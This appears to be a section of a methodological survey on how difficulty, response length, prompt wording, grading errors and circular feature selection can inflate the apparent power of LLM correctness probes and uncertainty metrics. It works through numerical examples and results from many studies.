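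Collecting more attempts per question doesn't help. With n questions and the same number of attempts at each, λ equals (1 − ηᵧ²) / n, where ηᵧ² is the share of the outcome variance between questions. In the example, this is (1 − 0.64) / 100 = 0.0036. Adding questions makes λ smaller but doesn't change the weight of the within-group term in the earlier formula for correlations.

A metric with real information about single responses, on a scale comparable across questions, would also order more of the different-question pairs correctly. If it ranked every failure above every success of equal difficulty, it would order the 45,000 tied pairs correctly and raise the pooled AUROC to 0.99. A high pooled AUROC can therefore result from question difficulty, from information about single responses, or from both.

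### Results with the question held fixed

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of pairs across 60 combinations of five models, three benchmarks and four measures of certainty. One measure was the logit gap. A logit is the raw score from which a model calculates a token's probability. The gap is the difference between the logits of the most probable and the twentieth most probable next token, averaged over the response, and a larger gap indicates greater certainty.

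On average, the logit gap ranked the correct response above the incorrect one in 58.3% of same-question pairs and 80.1% of different-question pairs, with ties counting half. Different-question pairs made up 99.05% of the total, so the pooled AUROC, 0.799, was close to the different-question figure. The different-question figure was higher than the same-question figure in all 60 combinations, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 47 of them.

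Part of this difference comes from questions that a model always or never solves, which can only appear in different-question pairs. Zhou and colleagues kept only the questions that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and calculated how often the question with the higher success rate also had the higher average logit gap. This restriction lowered the figure from 0.740 to 0.666. The within-question AUROC was 0.615, and the interval for the difference between the two now included zero. The contrast for the logit gap is therefore much weaker among questions of intermediate difficulty.

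Bulut examined a series of papers in which probes on hidden states (activations) predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.95, in one case from the first four tokens of the response. To test how well difficulty alone predicts correctness, Bulut took 192,315 responses by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems and predicted each outcome from the model's other attempts at the same problem. The AUROC was 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt and the predictions used neither the response itself nor the question's text.

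Bulut then rebuilt the four-token probe using public data from a 7-billion-parameter model that had answered each of 128 mathematics problems 256 times. The pooled AUROC closely matched the 0.84 in the original paper. For the within-question test, Bulut used all the responses to the 22 problems that had enough of both correct and incorrect answers.

| Tokens into the response | Pooled AUROC | Within-question AUROC |
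|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

The within-question confidence intervals included 0.5 at all ten positions Bulut tested. The pooled AUROC was high only at the start, which suggests that the probe was picking up traces of the prompt that faded as the response continued. At four tokens, the within-question interval ran from 0.466 to 0.527, so the average signal there must be very small. The result comes from one small model and one subject, and Bulut extracted the activations with a compressed copy of that model.

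A second experiment was less conclusive. Bulut ran two small models on 89 problems. The question-only baseline used the benchmark's difficulty level, the topic, simple text counts and the model's identity. Adding 15 metrics from the first 512 tokens raised the AUROC on held-out problems from 0.83 to 0.85. The 95% interval for the change ran from −0.054 to 0.167, so a moderate improvement remains possible.

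The same pattern appears in agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (EsfandyariDoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 80,036 attempts at programming tasks by an agent running on three models. A score equal to each model's failure rate on each task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and, necessarily, 0.500 within tasks. A predictor based on the agent's first five turns scored 0.686 pooled and 0.543 within tasks.

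The team also trained probes on the activations of two other models, each of which had attempted 500 tasks ten times. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for one and 0.509 for the other. The test on the first model had an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC of 0.554, so it probably would have detected a strong early signal but could have missed a weak one.

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) trained predictors of program correctness on one coding benchmark and tested them on another. The predictors transferred fairly well, largely because they identified problems on which the model tended to fail. They had limited ability to rank different programs for the same problem.

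### Difficulty in the activations

Linear probes can recover difficulty from activations quite accurately. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes on 60 models. For problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition, the best probe's predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with difficulty ratings based on students' results. For grade-school problems, with ratings based on language models' results, the best correlation was 0.58.

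Those two sets contain different problems, which could explain the gap. Lugoloobi and colleagues later removed this uncertainty by using both kinds of label on the same AMC problems. Correlations were still much higher for human difficulty (0.83 to 0.87) than for the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64).

Model difficulty and human difficulty also diverge as a model reasons for longer. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning level from low to high, the correlation between the probe's predictions of the model's success and its actual success fell from 0.58 to 0.40. The correlation between predicted model difficulty and human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45. When a model solves more of the problems students find hard, the problems that remain hard for it are different. Some of the drop from 0.58 to 0.40 may be noise, since five answers per question are too few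 to distinguish a 90% success rate from a 98% one.

Adjusting for human difficulty ratings only partly controls for how hard a question is for a model. *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026) used a probe to decide when a model should stop and ask a question about its own reasoning. The number of interventions correlated only weakly (0.143 to 0.179) with the benchmark's difficulty levels. Such a low correlation doesn't show that a metric is independent of difficulty, because the metric may still track what is hard for that particular model.

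When a claim is about questions, one can reasonably object to treating difficulty as a confounder at all. If difficulty means the model's own failure rate on a question, a metric that tracks it measures what the researcher wants to predict, and controlling for difficulty would remove the result. The researcher must still find out whether the metric's information is specific to the model or available to anyone who reads the question.

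In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, three models of similar size. They trained probes to predict whether one model, the target, would answer a question correctly, using either the target's own activations or another model's activations on the same question. On the full test sets, the probes on another model's activations did about as well as those on the target's own in mathematics, and also on factual questions for two of the three targets. Gemma's activations were often the best outside source for predicting whether the other models would answer correctly.

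Shared difficulty could produce this result even if each model also had some information of its own. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so signs that one would fail usually applied to the other. Ashuach and colleagues therefore kept the same probes but tested them only on questions where exactly one of the two models was right. Probes on the target's own activations then had a consistent advantage of about 5% on factual questions but no advantage in mathematics.

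The advantage on factual questions is evidence of model-specific information, perhaps about whether the model has retrieved the fact. But on these questions, anything an outside probe has learned about its own model's success favors the wrong prediction for the target, which lowers the probe's score. The 5% advantage therefore doesn't measure how much the target's activations would add on ordinary questions.

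*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) makes a comparison using a behavioral signal instead of a probe. In one reading comprehension test, GPT-4o's own decision on whether to commit to an answer predicted its correctness with an AUROC of 0.731. The consensus of several models did slightly better, at 0.751.

### Signals that survive

Some metrics do separate responses to the same question, as in the capitulation study by Aamir and Bin Adil. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) shows how much the evidence for such a metric can change as the controls improve. Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a model that passes each token through its 48 layers four times. He trained a probe on the model's activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning about logic puzzles, using only responses that had not stated an answer by that point.

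On the first set of puzzles, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. Kirin then generated 1,164 new puzzles, on which the activations added 0.153 to a baseline of token probabilities alone. When Kirin added six facts about the puzzle to the baseline, such as the number of proof steps, the gain shrank to 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

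When Kirin compared a correct and an incorrect response to the same puzzle, the probe ranked the correct one higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (interval 64% to 83%), so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The probe was right in 76% of the pairs where the incorrect response reached its answer sooner, compared with 52% of the others. This is consistent with the model rushing to a wrong answer. A simple classifier that used only the words did as well as the probe.

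The finding may not extend far beyond these puzzles. On grade-school mathematics, the probe ranked the correct response higher in 53% of pairs, and in 57% for a related version of the model. Both intervals included 50%.

Within-question signals also tend to appear late in a response. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the first tokens indicated which questions were hard but barely distinguished between responses to the same question. The logit gap in the final answer alone had an average within-question AUROC of 0.633, slightly higher than that of the gap over the whole response. For the programming agents, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.517 after two turns to 0.653 after twenty, although the later figure covers only attempts that lasted that long. In a group of attempts that all lasted at least ten turns, it still rose from 0.509 at the first turn to 0.598 at the tenth.

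Averages can hide a strong signal in a few questions. Bulut trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems, and the probes for three of them reached AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 at the fourth token. These three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, failed responses were a sixth to a quarter as long as successful ones, because the model had answered without much reasoning.

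### Controls and their limits

The most direct control compares failed and successful responses to the same question, so it can use only questions with both outcomes. If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, ten attempts will include a failure about 40% of the time. In the three large agent datasets and the two sets used for the probes, between 22% and 41% of the combinations of task and model had both outcomes. The result therefore applies to questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and there may be few of these for a strong model.

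Within-question tests also have less statistical power than one would expect from the number of responses. In the example with 1,000 responses, the within-question AUROC of a metric unrelated to failure would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.032. A study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a true AUROC of about 0.59. If the model instead solved every question five times out of ten, the standard deviation would be 0.019 and the detectable AUROC about 0.55.

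Researchers must also decide how to average across questions. Counting every pair equally gives the most weight to questions with a success rate near 50%. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) counts every question equally, which gives more influence to questions with only one or two failures. For the logit gap, the first method gives 0.583 and the second 0.615. A similar choice arises when a benchmark has several parts of unequal difficulty. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) uses the plain average of the parts' AUROCs as its main result, because pooling would reward a score for ranking the parts by difficulty.

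Matched pairs, with one failure and one success from each question, make the same comparison easy to test. They hold the question fixed but not the length or wording of the responses. They can also help in training, because a probe trained on pooled data may learn difficulty as the easiest way to reduce its errors and miss a weaker signal within questions. To allow for this, Bulut subtracted each problem's average activations before training a new probe. The new probe still scored 0.490 at the fourth token but reached 0.556 at the 32nd. When EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues trained a predictor to rank attempts at the same task, it reached only 0.547 after five turns.

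With one response per question, researchers have to test whether the metric improves on a question-only baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes such a baseline, built from features of the prompt, as the control that probing studies most often omit. If the baseline measures difficulty badly, the metric can improve on it just by measuring difficulty better, which probably explains part of Kirin's first result. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt is a more demanding comparison, though it is no longer a question-only baseline. When Kirin added those activations, the first 48 tokens of reasoning still contributed 0.049 (interval 0.008 to 0.089).

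Leave-one-out pass rates, which Bulut used for DeepSeek-R1, need no features. They show how well past results on a question predict the next one, which suits the pooled comparison, but they are misleading within questions. If a model solves a question nine times out of ten, the leave-one-out pass rate is 8/9 for each success and 9/9 for the failure. The failure always appears to be the safest attempt, so the within-question AUROC is 0. The pooled AUROC can also be lowered. In the worked example it would be 0.81, compared with 0.90 for a score that gave each question's true difficulty.

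Researchers can also divide questions into difficulty strata and calculate the AUROC in each. This reduces the confounding but doesn't eliminate it, because difficulty still varies within each stratum. Suppose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and the five strata are each 20 percentage points wide. A score that measures only difficulty would have an AUROC of 0.83 overall, and would still have about 0.57 in the middle stratum and 0.69 in the easiest and hardest ones.

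Some researchers also use regression to adjust for difficulty. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) removes the effects of difficulty, response length and problem source from a probe's scores before calculating its AUROC. It also separately compares cases with similar lengths and similar initial chances of success. Neither method can remove differences in difficulty that the control variables don't measure.

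### Uses for a difficulty detector

A metric that tracks only difficulty can still save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes on the prompt to send each question to one of several models. On one mathematics benchmark, this method matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. Zhou and colleagues used certainty in the first 1,000 tokens to decide how many responses to sample for each question. This cut generated tokens by 82%, while majority-vote accuracy fell only from 78.71% to 78.44%. Weighting the votes by certainty near the end of each response then raised accuracy to 79.54%.

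A pooled ranking is also appropriate when a developer must decide which answers to check, because those answers are usually to different questions. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, assumed that people could review 5% of a model's answers to mathematics questions. In all six combinations of model and dataset, reviewing the answers that a probe ranked as riskiest caught more errors than relying on the model's own judgment of its answers. The median gain in the share of all errors caught was 7.4 percentage points. The probe's AUROC was lower whenever Gulati and Wunder trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, so a developer would need to train it on labeled answers from the intended use.

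These results support the claim that a metric can rank questions, or answers to different questions, by risk of failure. They don't show that it can identify the best of several responses to one question or detect when an attempt is going wrong. Which policy worked for the programming agents depended on this distinction. With a budget of 2 million tokens, the agents solved an average of 162 tasks when tasks were chosen by estimated success rate and token use, compared with 53 when tasks were taken in turn. Some of that gain came from knowing each task's average token use, which a developer wouldn't know for new tasks.

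In a separate test, EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues added a monitor that stopped attempts it predicted would fail. It didn't increase the number of tasks solved at any budget. They estimated that, at the budgets where such a monitor could help, it would need a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93. The early monitors they tested had 0.50 to 0.55.

Even for allocating compute, the riskiest questions are not always the best choice, since a model may keep failing them however many times it tries. In both of their experiments, Gulati and Wunder raised accuracy more by giving extra attempts to the 10% of questions their probe ranked as riskiest than by giving them to a random 10%. Choosing questions with the probe beat using the model's own judgment in only one experiment, where that judgment was weaker.

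## Response length, prompt wording and grading errors

Questions of equal difficulty can differ in wording, and responses to the same question can differ in length. An internal metric may track wording or length instead of anything specific to failure. Both may also affect how graders score responses, so a metric can correlate with recorded failures even if it is unrelated to actual failures.

### Partial correlation

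A partial correlation measures how two variables relate after removing the linear effect of a third. To hold response length fixed, a researcher predicts the metric from length with a straight line, does the same for failure, and correlates what the two lines leave unexplained. With m for the metric, f for failure and l for length, the formula is

r_mf·l = (r_mf − r_ml × r_fl) / √[(1 − r_ml²)(1 − r_fl²)]

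Suppose the metric and failure correlate at 0.4, and each correlates at 0.6 with response length. The partial correlation controlling for length is (0.4 − 0.36) / 0.64 = 0.06, so length accounts for nearly all of the correlation. If the metric correlated with length at only 0.3 and the other two correlations stayed the same, the partial correlation would be 0.29.

Failure rates don't always change linearly with response length. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that interpret chest X-rays, 59% of the shortest fifth of responses contained made-up findings, compared with 35% of the next fifth and 75%, 93% and 97% of the three longest fifths. A linear adjustment for length would leave some of its effect in such data.

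Researchers can use the logarithm of length instead, or compare responses of similar length, but the result may depend on which they choose. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) related the path of a model's activations during a response to problem difficulty. After adjusting for log length, one measure of the path still correlated with difficulty on programming problems, with a median correlation of 0.41 across six reasoning models. The strength of the correlation depended on the form of the adjustment, and the correlation mostly vanished on mathematics problems.

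Some metrics pass this kind of test easily. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divided responses into four length bands, and its activation-based detector had an AUROC between 0.955 and 0.980 in every band.

### Length as a rival detector

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no support in the material the model received. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared hallucination detectors with simple measures of length on answers by Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to three sets of factual questions. Two of the detectors, effective rank and Eigenscore, use activations. Effective rank is the estimate of dimensionality that Ogunade also used, and Eigenscore measures how much the activations vary across several answers to a question. Semantic entropy groups several answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Perplexity is high when the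 model gave its own tokens low probabilities.

| Measure | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Mistral | Correlation with length, Llama | Correlation with length, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Effective rank | 0.678 | 0.697 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 | | |
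| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 | | |
| Standard deviation of their lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 | | |

For Mistral, average length beat every detector in the table except semantic entropy. For Llama, the standard deviation of lengths beat both activation-based detectors. Length accounts for 80% of the variance in Eigenscore on Mistral's answers. Similar AUROCs don't prove that a detector measures only length, because two scores can have the same AUROC but catch different errors. But a paper that reports an AUROC of 0.70 for Eigenscore without a length baseline has not shown that achieving it requires activations.

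*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) found that length played a less consistent role. The study tested 46 uncertainty measures on three models and examined length in RAGTruth, a dataset of summaries, answers and reports in which people marked every unsupported passage. For Llama-2-13B, the hallucination rate rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of responses to 0.85 in the longest. Token count predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.75, higher than that of any uncertainty measure.

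Part of this rise probably comes from the grading rule, since a single unsupported passage makes a response count as hallucinated. If every sentence had an independent 10% chance of being unsupported, a 3-sentence response would count as hallucinated 27% of the time and an 18-sentence response 85% of the time.

The uncertainty measures had no consistent relationship with length. The probability of the whole response falls with every added token, but on Mistral's responses it did more than track length, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.75 within each fifth. On both Llama models, it was near or below chance within the fifths. The AUROC of a measure based on attention weights rose from 0.50 on Llama-2-13B's shorter responses to 0.77 on its longer ones, but showed no such trend on Mistral's. Token count scored 0.54 to 0.57 within fifths, as expected when length barely varies. Researchers therefore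 need to check the effect of length separately for each model and metric.

The relation between length and failure can change direction depending on what researchers hold fixed. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues cite an analysis of 9,374 attempts by coding agents, in which failed attempts were longer than successful ones by the same agent. The relation often reversed in comparisons of different agents on the same task.

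### Prompt wording and the knowledge cutoff

A single word can produce a strong correlation. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small, an early language model, 300 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it should complete with "Mary". They searched 24,576 sparse autoencoder features for those that differed between successes and failures. The strongest, labeled "cryptographic keys", was active in 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes.

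These are also the counts for sentences in which the object was "the keys". The model failed on 93.3% of those sentences and 7.5% of the others, so searching the prompts for the word would have predicted failure equally well. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the feature from the activations, accuracy on the "keys" sentences fell from 6.7% to 4.4% instead of recovering. In five repetitions with new sentences, the word caused failures every time, but this feature ranked first only once.

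Prompt format can have the same effect on a whole benchmark. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses a model's internal states. On the RAGTruth benchmark, it had an AUROC of 0.73 for Llama-2-7B. In one of RAGTruth's three tasks, the model has to turn structured data into text. It hallucinated in 86% of those responses, compared with 52% and 46% in the other two tasks. A rule that flagged all the data-to-text responses and no others had an AUROC of 0.71.

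Within the three tasks, ReDeEP scored 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58. The data-to-text prompts contain JSON, and a linear probe on Llama-2-7B's activations identified these prompts perfectly. Any detector trained or tuned on the combined data could use that cue.

A probe can also predict correctness by detecting whether a question is about something recent, if the test mixes well-known older facts with events after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends). To separate recency from correctness, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* added obscure older facts, such as the winner of the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. The small model Qwen3-1.7B failed on about two thirds of these.

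The study also trained four prompt-feature baselines. The first used the words of the question, and the second used numerical features of its text. The third added the subject area, and the fourth also added whether the fact was well known, obscure or recent. The table compares the accuracy of Qwen's probes with that of the strongest applicable baseline.

| Prediction | Questions | Probe's advantage, percentage points |
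|---|---|---|
| Correct or not | All 784 | +2.4 |
| Correct or not | Before the cutoff | +3.0 |
| Correct or not | Obscure, before the cutoff | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | All with either outcome | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | After the cutoff | +9.6 |

The advantages for correctness are within the variation between test folds, which had a standard deviation of 3 to 6 points, while those for refusal are about four times that variation. The researcher could therefore use the activations to predict whether Qwen was about to refuse, but they were little help in predicting whether its answer would be right. For Llama 3.2 3B, however, the correctness probe beat the prompt baselines by 24.9 points on PopQA, another set of factual questions, compared with 4.4 for Qwen.

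A baseline built only from words may be too easy to beat. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) trained a probe to predict when misleading shortcuts in physics problems would affect a model. The probe beat a word-based classifier by 0.11 AUROC, but it beat a predictor fitted to the entropy of the model's outputs by only 0.033, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.141. A probe's advantage also depends on when researchers read the activations. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes did only modestly better than a word-based classifier before the model reasoned, and substantially better afterwards.

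### The model's opinion of its own answer

A probe trained to detect correct answers may instead detect answers that the model believes are correct. These are usually the same answers, so ordinary test data can't show which of the two the probe detects. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) looked at cases where they differ.

Four models answered questions about mathematics and film actors, eight times per question. When a model answered a question correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once, Lu took one answer of each kind, asked the model whether it believed each was correct, and kept the pair if the model was confident in both judgements. The models rejected some correct answers and endorsed some incorrect ones.

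Lu then computed a direction by subtracting the mean activations for incorrect answers from those for correct ones, without using the model's judgements. A direction that represented correctness should score correct but rejected answers higher than wrong but endorsed ones. When Lu tested the direction from one subject on the other, the wrong but endorsed answers tended to score higher in all eight tests, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874.

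Lu also estimated separate directions for self-judgement and correctness. The self-judgement direction still transferred better in all eight tests after adjustment for token count and response probability, so length doesn't explain the result.

The conflict cases are a selected sample in which correctness and self-judgement are exact opposites, so even a slightly stronger response to self-judgement than to correctness reverses the ranking. Lu therefore repeated the analysis with all four types of answer and compared answers to the same question. Both the self-judgement direction and the correctness direction still tracked the model's self-judgement more than correctness.

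A probe of this kind can have a good overall AUROC. If a model endorses 80% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, a probe that detects only endorsement has an AUROC of 0.80. But it misses every wrong answer that the model endorses, and asking the model would miss the same errors.

### Errors made by the grader

Random grading errors make a metric look weaker. Suppose a share a of the answers marked correct really are correct, and a share b of those marked wrong really are wrong. If the errors have nothing to do with the metric, a derivation by Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, simplifies to

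measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With a and b both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. Correlations shrink for the same reason. The errors reduce every metric's distance from chance by the same proportion, so with enough data the best metric still ranks first.

Grading errors can make a metric appear related to failure when it isn't, if the errors depend on something the metric also tracks. Suppose there are 500 short and 500 long answers, with a true failure rate of 30% in both groups, and the metric has one value for short answers and a higher value for long ones. Its true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader wrongly fails 40% of the correct long answers and makes no other mistakes, the recorded failure rates are 30% for short answers and 58% for long ones. The metric then has an AUROC of 0.64 and a correlation of 0.28 with recorded failure.

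Santilli and colleagues found this problem in common practice. ROUGE-L, a widely used score, measures how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer. Its usual version gives lower scores to long answers, even correct ones. Some uncertainty measures, including those based on the probability of the whole response, also rise with length. Across four models and four datasets, length alone predicted errors about as well as many uncertainty measures when answers were graded using scores based on wording or similarity. It came last when language models graded the answers, and their grades agreed better with human grades on 450 answers.

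Length was a better predictor in *The Illusion of Progress*, even though a language model graded those answers too. The studies used different models and prompts, and *The Illusion of Progress* counted refusals as hallucinations. Counting them that way may have made length more predictive, because a refusal usually takes a whole sentence and a direct answer takes a few words.

Changing the grader also changed the results for activation-based metrics. In the same study, effective rank had an AUROC of 0.925 on one set of Mistral's answers when ROUGE-L graded them and 0.678 when a language model did. Repeating sentences in the answers, which added no information, raised a ROUGE-based AUROC on that set from 0.852 to 0.964.

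In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation. Sixty-one used automated grading, and only 14 of those checked it against human grades. They then graded answers by hand and ranked seven uncertainty measures with both human and automated grades. They sorted the automated graders by F1, which combines the share of answers marked correct that are correct with the share of correct answers that are marked correct. The table gives the average AUROC of two measures for Qwen2.5-7B's answers to trivia questions.

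| Grader | Semantic confidence | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Good automated (F1 above 0.7) | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Medium (0.3 to 0.7) | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Poor (below 0.3) | 0.71 | 0.96 |

With human grades, semantic confidence was the best of the seven measures and predictive entropy was the worst. With poor graders, predictive entropy ranked at or near the top. Random grading errors can explain why the better measure's score fell more with good graders, since it started further above 0.5, but not why a score rose from 0.67 to 0.96, although some noise is likely with only 100 answers.

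Graders with similar F1 scores could produce quite different rankings. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend checking the final result as well as the grader, by calculating each metric's AUROC with both human and automated grades on the same sample.

When a model grades its own answers, the grades may partly reflect its internal assessment of those answers. A probe that detects this assessment will then appear to detect correctness. In the confabulation study, Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers. Its grades agreed fairly well with those of a stronger model with web search (Cohen's kappa of 0.78), but the stronger model was stricter.

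### When adjusting is itself a mistake

Adjusting for length makes sense if length is a confounder, or if a developer wants to know what the metric adds to word count as a predictor of failure. It can mislead if failing affects length. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that models may write more to keep a false answer coherent, and that one error may lead to others. Suppose a metric correlates with failure at 0.4, and failure, which makes responses longer, correlates with length at 0.6. If the metric is related to length only through failure, the two correlate at 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Adjusting for length then lowers the metric's correlation with failure from 0.4 to 0.33, which removes part of a real relation.

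Length can also be a mediator, a step between what the metric measures and the failure. For example, a confused state might make a model ramble, and rambling might introduce errors. If the metric and failure each correlate with length at 0.6 and are related only through length, they correlate with each other at 0.36, and their partial correlation controlling for length is zero. A confounder with the same two correlations would give identical numbers, so a researcher can't use the partial correlation to tell which explanation is true. Measuring the metric at the end of the prompt helps a little, because the response's length can't affect it, though a feature of the question could still influence both.

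Experiments can show more about the effect of response length than statistical adjustment can. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) studied a model that made required disclosures 22 percentage points less often after training on response style. The researchers reproduced most of this gap by assigning target lengths to the responses. This shows that a change in length is enough to produce most of the gap, but not that the original training reduced disclosures by changing length.

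Another option is a grader that ignores length. In *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), removing an empathy-related direction from a Gemma model's activations shortened its replies to 66 words on average, compared with 100 when the researchers removed random directions. A language-model grader that tended to score longer replies higher gave the shortened replies lower empathy scores, but adjusting for length and prompt removed most of the drop in one type of empathy. Scores from a classifier that didn't reward length still fell, so the study relied on it.

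Controlling for the outcome is riskier still. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested whether a model's confidence in the first token of an answer merely tracked the answer's length. For Llama on PopQA, the correlation between confidence and length was −0.16, and −0.02 after controlling for correctness. The second figure describes answers with the same outcome, so it doesn't show whether confidence predicts correctness among answers of the same length. Controlling for an outcome can also create a correlation. If a metric and length are uncorrelated but each correlates with failure at 0.5, their partial correlation given failure is −0.25 / 0.75 = −0.33.

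Filtering responses by outcome has the same effect. Suppose a model would fail half of 1,000 questions, and a metric unrelated to failure is high for 500 of the questions. If the model declines to answer 60% of the 250 high-metric questions it would get wrong, and these refusals are dropped, the failure rate is 100 / 350, or 29%, for the remaining high-metric questions and 50% for the low-metric ones. The correlation between the metric and failure changes from zero to −0.21.

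Agnimo and colleagues dropped refusals from one of their four tasks, a set of short factual questions, so their results on that task apply only to questions the models answered. In the confabulation study, all 147 of Qwen's refusals were to questions about events after its cutoff. The study therefore compared refusals with wrong answers among these newer questions, which had both. Keeping only the older questions would also have removed the date as a cue, but it would have left no refusals to compare.

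## Metrics chosen with the outcomes they are tested on

Circular analysis means choosing or fitting a metric with a set of outcomes and then testing it on the same outcomes. A search through thousands of features, like Moghadasi and Ghaderi's, will find a strong correlation in a small set of prompts even if no feature is related to failure.

### The largest of many chance correlations

Suppose a team has 100 prompts with one graded response each and wants a metric that predicts failure. At each of the model's 32 layers, it takes the value at the last prompt token, the value at the last response token, and the average and maximum over the response, which makes 128 candidates. Running a sparse autoencoder on one layer adds another 16,384. The team correlates every candidate with failure, keeps the strongest, and reports its correlation and p-value from the same 100 prompts. That p-value would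 be valid only if the team had picked the metric before seeing any outcomes.

If a metric is unrelated to failure, its correlation over n prompts varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The largest of m independent correlations of this kind is roughly

√(2 ln m / n)

For 16,384 features and 100 prompts, this gives √(2 × 9.70 / 100) = 0.44, slightly above the true average of about 0.40. Without a correction for the number of features searched, a correlation of 0.40 over 100 prompts has a p-value of 0.00004. The same feature's expected correlation on new prompts is zero.

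The table gives the average size of the strongest chance correlation, in either direction, for independent candidates.

| Candidates | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 4,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (one per layer) | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 16,384 (one sparse autoencoder) | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 425,984 (one for each of 26 layers) | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The number of prompts matters much more than the number of candidates. Real features also overlap, so testing 16,384 of them amounts to fewer than 16,384 independent tries.

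Rarely active features can make the problem worse. Suppose 5 of the 100 prompts are failures and a feature is active on just one prompt. There is a 5% chance that this prompt is a failure, in which case the correlation is 0.44. A dictionary with 1,000 such features would contain about 50 with a correlation that high.

### Selecting a feature, fitting a direction and tuning a threshold

Fitting a direction inflates results more than selecting a feature, because every dimension adds a weight that can fit noise. Suppose the activations are pure noise in d independent dimensions, and half of n prompts are failures. If a researcher subtracts the mean activations for successes from those for failures and projects the same prompts onto the result, the AUROC will be about Φ(√(2d/n)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 prompts, that is 0.76 for 25 dimensions and 1.00 for 4,096.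 Real activations vary mostly along fewer dimensions, but the AUROC on the fitted prompts is still uninformative.

Results on held-out prompts are still biased if researchers train a probe at each of 32 layers, test all the probes on those prompts and report only the best layer's AUROC. With 50 failures and 50 successes, a probe with no predictive power has an expected AUROC of 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.058, so the best of 32 independent probes like this would average 0.62.

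Tuning a cutoff on a metric that is already defined inflates results less. With the same 100 prompts and a purely random metric, the best cutoff in either direction classifies about 58% of the prompts correctly. This tuning can't affect AUROC or correlation, which don't use a cutoff. Tuning a threshold inside the metric's definition, like the two in the deep-thinking ratio, can change both, because each setting produces a different metric.

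### The dispute over brain imaging

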